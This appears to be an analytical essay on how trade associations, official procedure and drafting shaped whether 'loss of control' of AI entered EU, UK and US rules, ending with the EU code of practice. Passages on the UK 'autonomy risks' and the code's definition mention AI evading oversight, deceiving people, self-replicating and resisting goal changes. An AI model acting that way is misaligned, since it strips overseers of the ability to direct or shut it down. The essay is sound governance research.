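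An association may also accept that a risk is real but assign it to someone else, such as a national security agency or the developers of the largest models. A hospital association has good reason to do this. If an association's own members train those models, assigning the risk to a government research institute shifts work away from the companies best placed to do it, but regulators still hear about the risk. Omission is therefore the response that most plausibly narrows the set of risks regulators recognize, and a count that combines it with denial or assignment overstates that narrowing.

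Real submissions can be hard to classify. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives of large US companies, told the White House in 2025 that AI regulation should address "evidence-based, real-world threats rather than conjectural harm". The statement doesn't specify a harm. A reader who considers loss of control speculative will take it as a denial of that risk, but it could equally refer to mass unemployment. The rest of the submission never mentions loss of control either, so it is safer to classify the submission as omitting the risk than as denying it. An analyst should still record the demand for evidence separately, because a regulator who accepted it might later exclude the risk for lack of evidence.

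TechNet's *Comment on NSF RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) poses a similar problem. TechNet, an association of technology companies, recommended regulating AI sector by sector and relying on existing laws. In practice, this would leave each risk to the authority that supervises the industry concerned, and no such authority is obviously responsible for loss of control. The effect resembles assignment, but the recommendation concerns only the form of regulation, so it is not evidence of what TechNet thinks about the risk.

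### A worked example

In an invented example, an analyst collects 100 submissions from trade associations and 100 from academics across a dozen consultations. Loss of control is mentioned in 14 of the association submissions and 32 of the academic ones. That difference looks like good support for the narrowing account.

The analyst then separates consultations on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) from those on other subjects, such as hiring software or medical devices.

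| Subject of the consultation | Associations mentioning loss of control | Academics mentioning loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Other subjects | 4 of 80 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| All | 14 of 100 (14%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Associations and academics mention loss of control equally often within each kind of consultation. They differ overall only because academics sent 60 percent of their submissions to consultations on frontier models, while associations sent 20 percent. If associations had divided their submissions as academics did, the expected share mentioning the risk would have been 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%, the same as the academics' share. Statisticians call this confounding, because the subject of the consultation affects how often loss of control comes up and also differs between the groups.

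The split does not fully clear the associations. If they could have answered more of the frontier consultations and chose not to, they avoided raising the risk by not responding. Comparing only the submissions they sent would miss this, so an analyst should also record which associations sent nothing.

Small samples are another difficulty. With 20 association submissions on frontier models, a 95 percent confidence interval around a figure of 50 percent runs from about 30 to 70 percent, so equal percentages could hide a substantial difference in either direction. Real consultations can have samples this small. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of calls for comment on AI in three countries, counts 30 business and trade associations among the Australian respondents, or 6.7 percent of the total, and only nine in one of the other countries. Some governments also withhold the information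 needed to make the comparison. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises more than 60 pieces of feedback on its draft without naming who made which point, although some respondents published their own.

Academics are a doubtful baseline because some of them study unfamiliar risks for a living, which trade associations don't do. Even a gap that remains after the split might reflect only this difference in occupation. What an association's members told the same regulator is a better guide to what the association could have raised.

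In the earlier example of 20 association submissions on frontier models, ten mention loss of control. If 18 of the 20 associations have at least one member company that raised the risk in its own answer to the same consultation, at least eight associations omitted something a member had told the regulator. If only four have such a member, at least six associations raised the risk when none of their members had, which would count against the narrowing account. In both cases, associations as a group match academics exactly.

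This method can be unfair to large associations. If each of 200 members independently has a 2 percent chance of mentioning loss of control, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. The association's silence would then almost always look like an omission, even though on average 196 of the 200 members were silent too. It is fairer to measure the share of responding members that raised the risk, and to look separately at those that build the most capable models. An association can reasonably leave out one member's eccentric worry, but it has less excuse for leaving out a risk that every member with relevant knowledge mentioned.

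Any comparison of submissions should also account for length, because a longer submission has room for more topics. Among the US comments that Tran and colleagues studied, a comment twice as long as another contained about 2.4 times as many citations, and longer comments may likewise mention more risks. An association should not be counted as more attentive to loss of control than one of its members merely because one paragraph of its forty-page submission mentions the risk and the member's four pages do not.

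Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and trade associations divide the work, with associations supplying the legal and governmental arguments. Associations also seem to do little research of their own. Only 7 of the 443 works they cited came from the association itself, compared with 117 of 748 for businesses. An association might therefore leave loss of control to a member with a research department, and the regulator would still hear about it if that member sent its own submission. But many small companies rely on the association to speak for them. If they worry about loss of control and the association omits it, the regulator won't hear about their concern. An analyst would have to survey these companies to learn whether they have that concern, because they sent no submissions of their own.

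### Companies and associations in the EU's 2020 consultation

No study has yet applied the whole method, but *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) provides part of the comparison. It examines responses to the consultation on the Commission's white paper, which preceded the AI Act and received 1,216 contributions between February and June 2020. Tallberg and colleagues excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. Of these, 201 came from business, a category that combines individual companies with business associations.

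Respondents rated the importance of six possible problems with AI, such as discrimination and inaccuracy, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Loss of control was not on the list. The average of the six ratings measures concern. The average of respondents' ratings of six possible mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and good training data, measures how strict they wanted the law to be. Some respondents skipped questions, so the estimates use 411 responses for concern and 427 for strictness.

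| Respondents | Number in the sample | Concern about AI | Strictness wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business was less concerned than every other group, though its average was near the upper end of the scale. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Business preferred somewhat laxer rules but still favoured several mandatory requirements.

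These figures fit poorly with the idea that business steers regulators towards compliance harms. Most of the six problems were such harms, and Tallberg and colleagues found similar results when they analysed each question separately. So companies and associations together rated even discrimination and inaccuracy as less important than other respondents did. They might have rated loss of control lower still, but the Commission did not ask about it. The averages measure how worried respondents were about a fixed list of problems, not whether business narrows what gets onto the list.

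As a check on their results, Tallberg and colleagues split the business category into companies and associations in the online appendix to the published article. Companies were somewhat less concerned than associations, and the two wanted similarly strict rules. On these six problems, then, there is no sign that associations toned down companies' views. This is the closest the consultation record comes to a direct comparison of associations with companies, and it goes against the narrowing account.

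The result is still weak evidence. The companies that responded were not necessarily members of the associations that responded, so it does not show what any particular association did with its members' views. Differences in sector could also explain the associations' greater concern. About a quarter of the business respondents worked in technology, and they were roughly 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, although the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The associations may have come more often from manufacturing or retail. Comparing associations with businesses in the same sector would help to settle this.

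Business respondents were also less concerned about AI, and wanted less strict regulation, in countries with stronger AI industries. Tallberg and colleagues used a 0-to-10 index of commercial AI activity. Between the lowest and highest scores, the predicted concern of business respondents fell from about 4.1 to 3.8, and the strictness they wanted fell from 4.4 to 4.1. The gap between business and everyone else was therefore wider where companies had more to gain from AI. Commercial interest could explain this pattern, but so could familiarity with the technology, which may make people more confident that they can manage it.

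Respondents could also write comments in their own words. Two associations used theirs to object to the burden of regulation, but neither gave a reason to prioritise one kind of risk over another. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that strict liability, which makes a company pay for damage even if it was not at fault, "would have a chilling effect on innovation". DIGITALEUROPE wanted the law to avoid burdensome requirements for companies that sell across the world.

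### The US AI Action Plan comments of 2025

A newer and much larger collection comes from the United States, where the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public in February 2025 what a national AI Action Plan should include. It published 10,068 responses that April. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify them all.

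The close reading covered six industry associations: the AI Alliance, Business Roundtable, the Business Software Alliance, Chamber of Progress, the Global Data Alliance and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Carvão and colleagues grouped a seventh body, the National Venture Capital Association, with the investment firms, although it also represents companies. This choice affects their conclusions, because they report that the six associations tended to share the views of established technology companies, while venture capital was the most hostile to regulation.

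The associations mostly asked for conditions that would help their members do business. The Business Software Alliance wanted a single flexible standard for AI governance in place of separate rules from every agency and state. The Global Data Alliance focused on cross-border data transfers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported targeted export controls but warned that excessive ones would put U.S. companies at a disadvantage. In general, the associations preferred voluntary, risk-based frameworks to binding duties and wanted a national law that would override state laws.

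Carvão and colleagues sorted opinions into six "worldviews". "Accelerationists" want speed and little regulation, "responsible AI advocates" emphasise fairness and transparency, and "open AI innovators" favour open-source models and shared data. "Public interest AI" concerns rights and equal treatment, while "national security hawks" treat AI as a strategic asset. "Safety advocates" want to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced systems. Safety advocacy was largely absent from industry, with Anthropic the notable exception.

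That finding is only limited evidence for the narrowing account. One frontier developer did raise a subject that industry as a whole did not, but the safety category is much wider than loss of control. The passages that Carvão and colleagues quote from Anthropic concern government tests for dangers to national security, protection of models from theft, and export controls. Those measures could help against loss of control, but they also address catastrophic misuse and competition with other states. Carvão and colleagues also count Intel as a safety advocate because it proposed security features in computer chips and ways to keep data private, though a company can support both without having any opinion on whether AI systems might escape control.

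The same industry respondents rarely mentioned discrimination or equity, which came up mainly in civil society submissions. The Action Plan comments therefore provide little evidence that industry bodies steer officials towards compliance harms. Business Roundtable's submission, for example, discusses access to government data, permits for data centres, research funding, worker training and export controls. It mentions bias once, as something that better government datasets could reduce, and cites state privacy laws as an example of the burden created by inconsistent rules. An official would learn very little from it about any harm from AI.

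This may reflect how the request was worded. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the archive kept by a federal office that coordinates computing research, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", so respondents who wanted influence had good reason to write about competitiveness. However, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing in its response to the same request, so the wording did not prevent companies from discussing severe risks.

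The automated part of the study is less informative about trade associations than its size suggests, because the researchers instructed the model to put every trade association in "civil society", together with individuals, universities, charities, governments and large companies outside technology. After the model had discarded 485 comments as frivolous, off-topic or too vague, this category held 9,318 comments, compared with 249 for "small tech" and 16 for "big tech". A group this large and varied hides any pattern among the associations. In the headline contrast between industry and civil society, the automated results also count associations as civil society, even though the close reading treats them as industry voices.

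The labels are uncertain as well. Before the main analysis, Carvão and colleagues compared two language models, which agreed on the type of institution in about 99 percent of cases and on the worldview in about 85 percent. They then refined the instructions and used the cheaper model for the full collection. How good 85 percent is depends on how often two classifiers would agree by chance. Take a yes-or-no label that each of two models gives to 10 percent of comments. If both assigned it at random, they would agree on "yes" in 1 percent of cases and on "no" in 81 percent, which makes 82 percent in total. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

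κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 85 percent would be a poor result for that label. The actual task had six worldviews, which lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the overall result was probably much better than 0.17. But a good average can hide poor agreement on an uncommon label, and "safety advocate" was uncommon in industry. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

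The word "containment" is a likely source of mistakes. The instructions listed typical phrases for each worldview, and "containment" appears under both "safety advocate", where it means keeping an AI system within limits, and "national security hawk", where it means holding back a rival country. The researchers also told the model to consider a comment's purpose and not to rely on key phrases alone, which should have reduced the confusion.

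A more serious limit for this question is that the model gave each comment at most two worldviews. The instructions also told it to choose "national security hawk" for comments that stressed American leadership in international competition. An association might open with American leadership, spend most of its submission asking for less regulation and include one serious page on loss of control. The model would probably label it a national security hawk and an accelerationist, and the results would not show the page on loss of control. More generally, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) caution in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that language models' assessments of AI legislation vary with the prompt and the model.

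### A direct test with the "Trade Group" tag

An analyst could begin a direct test with the public dataset behind *The People Have Spoken*. Each record has a broad category and one or more specific tags, and "Trade Group" is one of the possible tags. Anyone can download the data and use this tag to separate trade associations from the rest of the civil society category.

An analyst would need to check the tag by hand, because the instructions did not define it. The model may have applied it to farmers' groups or trade unions and missed associations with unusual names. The analyst would then have to fetch the original submissions from NITRD, since the dataset records worldviews and a one-sentence justification but not which risks each respondent mentioned. Two readers could classify every passage on loss of control as a denial, a relabelling, an assignment or a plain statement of the risk,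 ideally without knowing who wrote it. Submissions with no such passage would count as omissions. Finally, the analyst would match each association with its members as of March 2025 and compare its submission with theirs.

Every respondent answered the same request within the same few weeks, so neither the confounding in the worked example nor the wording of the request could explain a gap between an association and its members. A gap might still reflect the length of the responses or a division of labour, and finding no gap would be hard to interpret if hardly any company had raised loss of control. But a consistent gap would be much better evidence than the general impression that industry was quiet about safety.

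The collection also lets an analyst test the prediction that an association of frontier developers would raise loss of control more readily than a broad one such as Business Roundtable. In *FMF Response* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by companies developing frontier AI, describes its work as developing industry practices for managing the most significant national security risks, among others. This is closer to catastrophic risk than anything in Business Roundtable's submission. But "national security" could refer to weapons, loss of control or both, so readers would have to look for a description of systems escaping control before counting the response as a mention of loss of control. DIGITALEUROPE's *Response to the Request for Information* (2025) opens with the benefits of AI and the case for transatlantic cooperation. The association also answered the EU's consultation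 in 2020, so an analyst could compare what it told the two governments five years apart.

Nobody appears to have published this test, though several projects measure something close to it. Tran and colleagues separate trade associations from companies but record the sources these groups cite. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models can help with comments on proposed US rules, groups companies, trade associations and industry coalitions as a single type of respondent. *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' society IAPP, compares the Action Plan comments with the White House's priorities.

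Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, come closest to studying influence. They used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to compare comments from different types of respondents with the finished plan. Individuals worried about how AI would affect people's lives, while other respondents were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. This does not show that industry influenced the plan, because the executive order behind the consultation had called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI before anyone commented. Topic modelling can also miss a rare subject, because one paragraph on loss of control in a long submission may not form a topic.

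The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, used AI to extract policy recommendations from the 10,068 submissions. According to Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025), users can sort the database's more than 4,700 recommendations by topic, type of organisation and the government agency that would have to act. An analyst could quickly find associations that asked for research into keeping AI systems under control, but would miss any that described the danger without recommending anything.

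## Whether submissions or official procedure decide which risks enter the rules

Respondents to a consultation mostly answer the questions officials ask, so a risk can be missing from the record because nobody cared about it or because officials didn't ask. If official procedure decides which risks enter the rules, the second explanation is more likely, and the final rules would have been much the same whoever had replied. We can test this view against two consultations, in the EU in 2020 and in the UK in 2023. In both, officials barely asked whether people could lose control of AI systems, yet the authorities later took up the problem.

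### What the Commission asked in 2020

The European Commission invited views on three topics: support for AI in the European economy, options for regulation, and safety and liability. The exact wording survives in a completed form, EDRi's *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. EDRi is a network of European digital rights organisations. The six concerns whose ratings Tallberg and colleagues averaged were:

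- AI may endanger safety
- AI may breach fundamental rights, such as privacy or workers' rights
- AI may lead to discriminatory outcomes
- AI may take actions for which nobody can explain the rationale
- AI may make it harder for people who have suffered harm to obtain compensation
- AI is not always accurate

There was no item for loss of control. A respondent who feared it could have given safety the top score, but so could one who was thinking of a faulty robot arm, and the scores don't distinguish between them. The item on unexplained actions is a little closer to loss of control, although an action nobody can explain may still be easy to stop.

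The next question asked openly for any other concerns. EDRi used it to object to AI in public services without democratic oversight, to opaque technology in private hands, and to collective harms that discrimination and data protection laws do not cover. It did not mention loss of control here either. One form is weak evidence, but EDRi is a digital rights network with no AI products to protect, so commercial interest cannot explain every such omission.

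A list of possible answers can strongly affect how people respond to a survey. In an experiment reported in 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. When the question was open, about 2 percent named any of four problems that the researchers had chosen because people seldom mention them. When interviewers read out those four and said respondents could name a different one, about 60 percent picked from the list. The Commission's 2020 list probably had a smaller effect, because organisations often have prepared positions and could both rate the listed concerns and add others. It would still have favoured the six listed concerns.

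A closed list of concerns also limits what officials can report. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from an electronics industry association, describes the Commission's summary of more than 1,250 replies as "focusing on quantitative aspects". The Commission could give a percentage for each concern on its list but not for those raised only in the open answers, and readers can easily mistake a missing figure for a lack of worry.

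The questionnaire also focused on individual uses, as the Act later did. The Commission asked which AI application or use worried respondents most, and EDRi's answer included predictive policing and lethal autonomous weapons. The questionnaire limited some open-ended answers to 500 characters, or roughly 80 words.

Even so, respondents could raise loss of control. The Commission's questionnaire asked how important human oversight was as a legal requirement, and respondents could attach position papers. If an association left loss of control out of its own paper, the questionnaire doesn't explain the omission.

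Some of the filtering may have happened even earlier, in the Commission's expert group of 2018, where technology companies and DIGITALEUROPE had seats. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, wrote in 2019 about drafting "red lines" for AI that Europe should never allow, one of which covered AI that people can no longer understand and control. He said many industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase. This is one participant's account, and the representatives seem to have objected to absolute bans in general. But if it is accurate, industry helped weaken a proposal about control before the Commission had drafted any consultation questions, which official procedure alone does not explain.

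### Which arguments survived into the AI Act

Lake's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?*, supports the procedure account more directly. It compares the 2020 position papers with the Act the EU adopted in 2024. The analysis covers 326 of the 440 papers. It excludes those that were too short or not in English, including a French submission from the CCBE, which represents Europe's bar associations.

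A program searched each sentence for keywords assigned to themes. The word "certification", for instance, put a sentence under standards. If a sentence matched several rules, the program kept the one with the highest weight, and explicit policy demands weighed more than descriptions. Each paper's profile consisted of its total weight for each theme, adjusted for length. Lake then used a clustering algorithm to sort the papers into six groups by the similarity of their profiles.

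The program also produced profiles of the 2020 white paper and the final Act. To compare a group with a policy text, Lake used cosine similarity, which treats two profiles as vectors *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if each theme makes up the same proportion of both and 0 if they have no theme in common. A group lost alignment if its profile was less similar to the Act than to the white paper.

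| Group of papers | Who wrote them | Main emphasis | Loss of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical governance | Mostly companies and academic institutions, with some standards bodies | Standards, certification, risk assessment | Smallest |
| General or mixed | A fairly even mix | Rights, safety and feasibility | Small |
| Rights | NGOs (43.5%), academic institutions and businesses (about 14.5% each), others | Fundamental rights, discrimination | Intermediate |
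| Medical and sectoral safety | Medical associations, health technology firms, patient groups | Patient safety, fit with existing rules | Larger than for rights |
| Innovation and competitiveness | Start-ups, innovation networks, business associations, some public bodies | Test environments, support for industry | Among the largest |
| Industry | Companies (41.9%), business associations (27.9%), others | Proportionality, legal certainty, feasible compliance | Among the largest |

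Between the white paper and the Act, the share of language about governance and regulation grew most. Prohibitions and controls on biometric surveillance also took up a larger share, while innovation, liability, and risk and safety took up less. Lake concludes that legal drafting filtered respondents' claims, because a statute could absorb those already worded as duties or procedures but not broad values or economic visions. The industry group's large loss of alignment counts against the view that industry got the law it asked for.

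The measurements are too unreliable to settle whether submissions or official procedure decide which risks enter the rules. One of the keywords for governance is "regulation", and the Act refers to itself as "this Regulation" throughout. Unless that phrase was removed before the analysis, the Act would have scored highly on governance whatever its content, and position papers that used the word often would have appeared to match it.

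The themes are also measured as shares, so a theme's share can fall while the number of sentences about it rises. If 15 of 100 coded sentences in a white paper concern safety, and 100 of 1,000 do in the resulting law, the share falls from 15 to 10 percent even though the law has more than six times as many sentences about safety. The decline in risk and safety language therefore does not mean that legislators dropped any risk. Part of the decline may also come from how the themes were labeled, since the program counted the phrase "high-risk", which appears throughout the Act, under the separate theme of risk assessment.

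A loss of alignment is equally easy to misread. If the industry group's similarity had fallen from 0.90 to 0.75 and the rights group's from 0.60 to 0.55, industry would have lost more but still ended up closer to the Act. Lake focuses on the change in similarity. One chart caption describes lower values as closer alignment, which contradicts the text and is probably a mistake.

It is also unclear how much of the papers the program captured. Lake reports that it coded about 9 percent of sentences on average, but an appendix puts the median share of uncoded sentences at 51.4 percent. With that median, at least half the papers had 48.6 percent or more of their sentences coded, so the average could not be below about 24 percent. On either figure, the program left a large part of what respondents wrote uncoded.

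The program had no theme for loss of control. It would have counted a warning that AI might evade its operators under safety or oversight if the warning contained the right keyword, and ignored it otherwise. The thesis therefore cannot show whether respondents raised this risk, let alone whether drafting removed it. Lake also acknowledges that similarity between texts is not evidence of cause. The comparison covers only the first and last documents, and in the four years between them ChatGPT appeared and legislators added a chapter that the Commission had not proposed.

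The result for the technical governance group is weak evidence about standards bodies in particular. They were a minority in that group, which was the largest of the six, and the Act relies on standards, so any submission about standards would have matched it well.

### How control problems reached the Act after 2022

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It did require human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, a safeguard that helps only while the system still responds to it.

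Member states first brought general-purpose AI into the text of the Act. A Slovenian compromise draft of November 2021 mentioned such systems mainly to exempt them, but in December 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Twelve members of the European Parliament, including its two lead negotiators on the Act, responded in April by promising rules for "very powerful" AI. Parliament's position of June 2023 included duties for developers of foundation models, another name for large general-purpose models.

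Negotiators agreed on the final law in December 2023. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing effort. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models.

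The wording shows that much of this came from documents that governments had negotiated earlier. The phrase about unintended issues of control also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries agreed to at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. The item on models that copy themselves matches a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published a few days before the summit. Self-replication was already listed in voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023.

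The wording about control came from agreements among governments, and partly from commitments by leading developers, made shortly before the final negotiations in Brussels. No consultation response appears among these sources. Matching wording shows where the drafters got their language but doesn't explain why they chose it, and people outside government had pressed for such rules. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had urged the EU to cover general-purpose systems since 2021.

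In September 2022 the Business Software Alliance led a joint industry statement against putting high-risk obligations on general-purpose AI. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models. The final EU AI Act imposed binding duties anyway, so whatever associations left out of their 2020 submissions did not keep control risks off the agenda.

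The same history is also a problem for the view that official procedure decides which risks enter the rules, because legislators added a chapter to cover the risk in a law organised by how AI is used. Procedure delayed recognition of the risk, but legislators then changed the procedure under political pressure.

In 2024, the EU AI Act mentioned loss of control only in a recital, which helps courts and officials interpret the law but imposes no duty of its own. The Act does not define the term, and its binding articles refer to systemic risks in general. The drafters of the code of practice therefore had to work out what developers should do about loss of control.

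### What respondents and officials contributed in the UK

The British white paper of March 2023 proposed that existing regulators apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The consultation on it had 33 questions, 12 of them closed, according to the UK government's response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* (2023), the form completed by the Publishers Association, a trade association, opens with one of the closed questions. Respondents rate how far they agree that requiring organisations to disclose their use of AI would ensure transparency.

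Another closed question was whether the principles, "when implemented effectively", would cover the risks posed by AI. A majority agreed, which is unsurprising because the question was premised on effective implementation. Respondents could then suggest what was missing and, in a later question, comment on flaws and gaps in the whole approach.

Officials analysed 359 written submissions and reported that "a few respondents" were concerned about existential risk. They define "some" as between a tenth and a fifth of those who answered and "a small number" as fewer than ten people or organisations, so "a few" presumably means at least ten but less than a tenth. This group may include respondents who meant catastrophic misuse. Likewise, only a few respondents proposed moratoriums or mandatory kill switches, which relate more directly to control.

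Officials asked three questions about foundation models: how they complicate legal responsibility, whether governments could use computing power to decide which models need oversight, and whether other approaches would work better. Many respondents thought foundation models might need rules of their own. Their reasons partly followed the questions. Nearly a quarter stressed the difficulty of assigning legal responsibility, and around a fifth worried about how the models use data. Respondents also favoured audits and evaluations, which some wanted to make mandatory. Fewer than ten asked for statutory requirements on foundation models when invited to suggest other approaches.

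The UK government went considerably further on the loss of human control. It included a section on "autonomy risks", where it reported that some experts expect future AI agents to be capable of reducing human control and increasing their own influence. It said the likelihood of this was debated. It then argued for binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, because no single regulator's remit covers those systems and competition between companies could undermine voluntary promises. It did not propose a bill or set a date.

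For the passage on autonomy, officials cited research on agents and their own discussion paper on frontier AI. They also drew on the November summit in their wider response. But they also mentioned "repeated calls" from respondents for measures aimed at foundation models. The submissions therefore supported regulating developers, mostly because of liability and data, and officials added control as another reason.

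This sequence fits the jumps in attention that the procedure account predicts. By then, the UK government had set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. But lobbying may also have mattered, because the formal consultation was only one way to reach officials. Officials also met 364 people at round tables and other meetings. Before the summit, the technology secretary asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. The NEPC, a policy centre for the engineering profession, refers to a round table on "AI Safety and Risk" that the British Computer Society led with the government's Office for AI in June 2023.

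We cannot tell from the published record whether trade associations were among the few respondents who raised existential risk, because officials grouped associations with companies and trade unions and, according to the Publishers Association form, the government would publish respondents' names and answers separately. Some associations also had an obvious reason to write about copyright instead. The government received a number of identical or very similar submissions from the creative industries, largely on that subject.

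### US state committees that never mentioned the risk

Official bodies can also go longer without mentioning a risk. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared reports from AI committees in 18 US states with 65 documents in a repository of research on AI risks. None of the 18 reports mentioned the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, while 48 percent of the research documents did. Half the reports discussed systems that work less well for some groups of people, compared with 17 percent of the research documents.

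That pattern is consistent with the narrowing account, and industry had plenty of access. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from academia and only three from civic groups. But every report omitted conflicting goals, so the data can't show whether committees with fewer industry participants would have raised them. Migineishvili and colleagues also compare general policy reports with publications that exist to classify AI risks, so some difference is inevitable. The committees' mandates may also explain the pattern, since eleven committees wanted to strengthen the state's economy and ten wanted to improve government services.

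At least one state later passed a law covering a risk that its committee had not mentioned. California's 2023 report was one of the 18, and in 2025 the state passed Senate Bill 53, which covers loss of control.

### Whether comments change rules in general

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examines more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It compares what commenters wanted with how the final rules differed from the proposals. Agencies tended to move towards the wishes of business but not those of other groups. This is evidence that who comments affects the final rule, at least for US rules of that period.

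In *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), Heike Klüver compared the Commission's position before and after consultation on 56 policy issues, using computer analysis of texts from 2,696 interest groups and companies. She found that success depended mainly on the combined information, public support and economic power of everyone lobbying on the same side of an issue. A small organisation could therefore win as part of a strong coalition, and a well-funded association could lose if its allies were weak.

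Both studies measure change on questions already on the agenda, so neither could show whether businesses had persuaded officials not to ask about loss of control. To see who had proposed the subject and who had argued for leaving it out, a researcher would need documents from before the consultation, such as early drafts of the questionnaire and records of officials' meetings.

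## How loss of control entered the EU code for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act's binding articles do not list the systemic risks that developers must assess, so the Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft a code of practice that lists them. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July 2025. Every version listed loss of control, although the second draft gave it a different name. The first two drafts also listed discrimination, a typical compliance harm, but the later versions did not.

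### The risk list in each version

The Commission consulted the public before drafting began. It received nearly 430 submissions from industry, academia and civil society, according to a catalogue entry for the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the think tank CSIS. It listed six systemic risks. AI News' *EU introduces draft regulatory guidance for AI models* mentions loss of control, cyber offences and biological risks among them, and Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds large-scale discrimination.

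The Act's recitals already mentioned problems of control, so the chairs did not need the 430 submissions to identify loss of control as a risk, though some submissions may have asked for it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains that the chairs considered whether a risk was specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, how quickly the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a developer could assess it. They also considered whether major international documents, such as the G7 code of conduct and the interim International AI Safety Report, recognised the risk. This gave an advantage to risks that governments and their scientific advisers had already written down.

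| Version | Risks every provider had to assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale discrimination | No separate tier |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | To be considered: failures of infrastructure, privacy, surveillance, illegal content, democratic processes, the environment and others |
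| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional: discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Providers must look for further systemic risks, using examples such as discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, and assess those they find |

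The second draft described "loss of human oversight" as the inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous models, and gave evading oversight and deceiving people as examples. The chairs moved automated AI research into this category because it could lead to unpredictable developments in the most capable models. The third draft went back to the name "loss of control". METR, an AI testing organisation, based a template for companies on that draft. The template, *Safety and Security Framework*, lists loss of control alongside weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

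*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, explains how the mandatory list affected what developers had to do. The requirements for each mandatory risk included setting a level at which it would be unacceptable. For an optional risk, the developer first decided whether it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced abilities. If the developer decided it was not, outside assessors did not have to examine that risk either.

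The final code dropped the separate list of optional risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess the four specified risks and are also expected to identify others. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider starts from five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. It then lists the risks its model might cause, analyses each one and decides which are systemic. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, welcomes the change in its *GPAI Code of Practice* and says that fundamental rights are no longer secondary in the code.

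A provider must now examine discrimination, but it can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. It cannot conclude this about loss of control, which is one of the code's four specified risks. For those four, the provider must also define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The final code therefore gives discrimination more weight than the third draft did, but less than the second.

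### What the definition covers

The final code defines loss of control as the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible origins, including misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that create or improve other models on their own.

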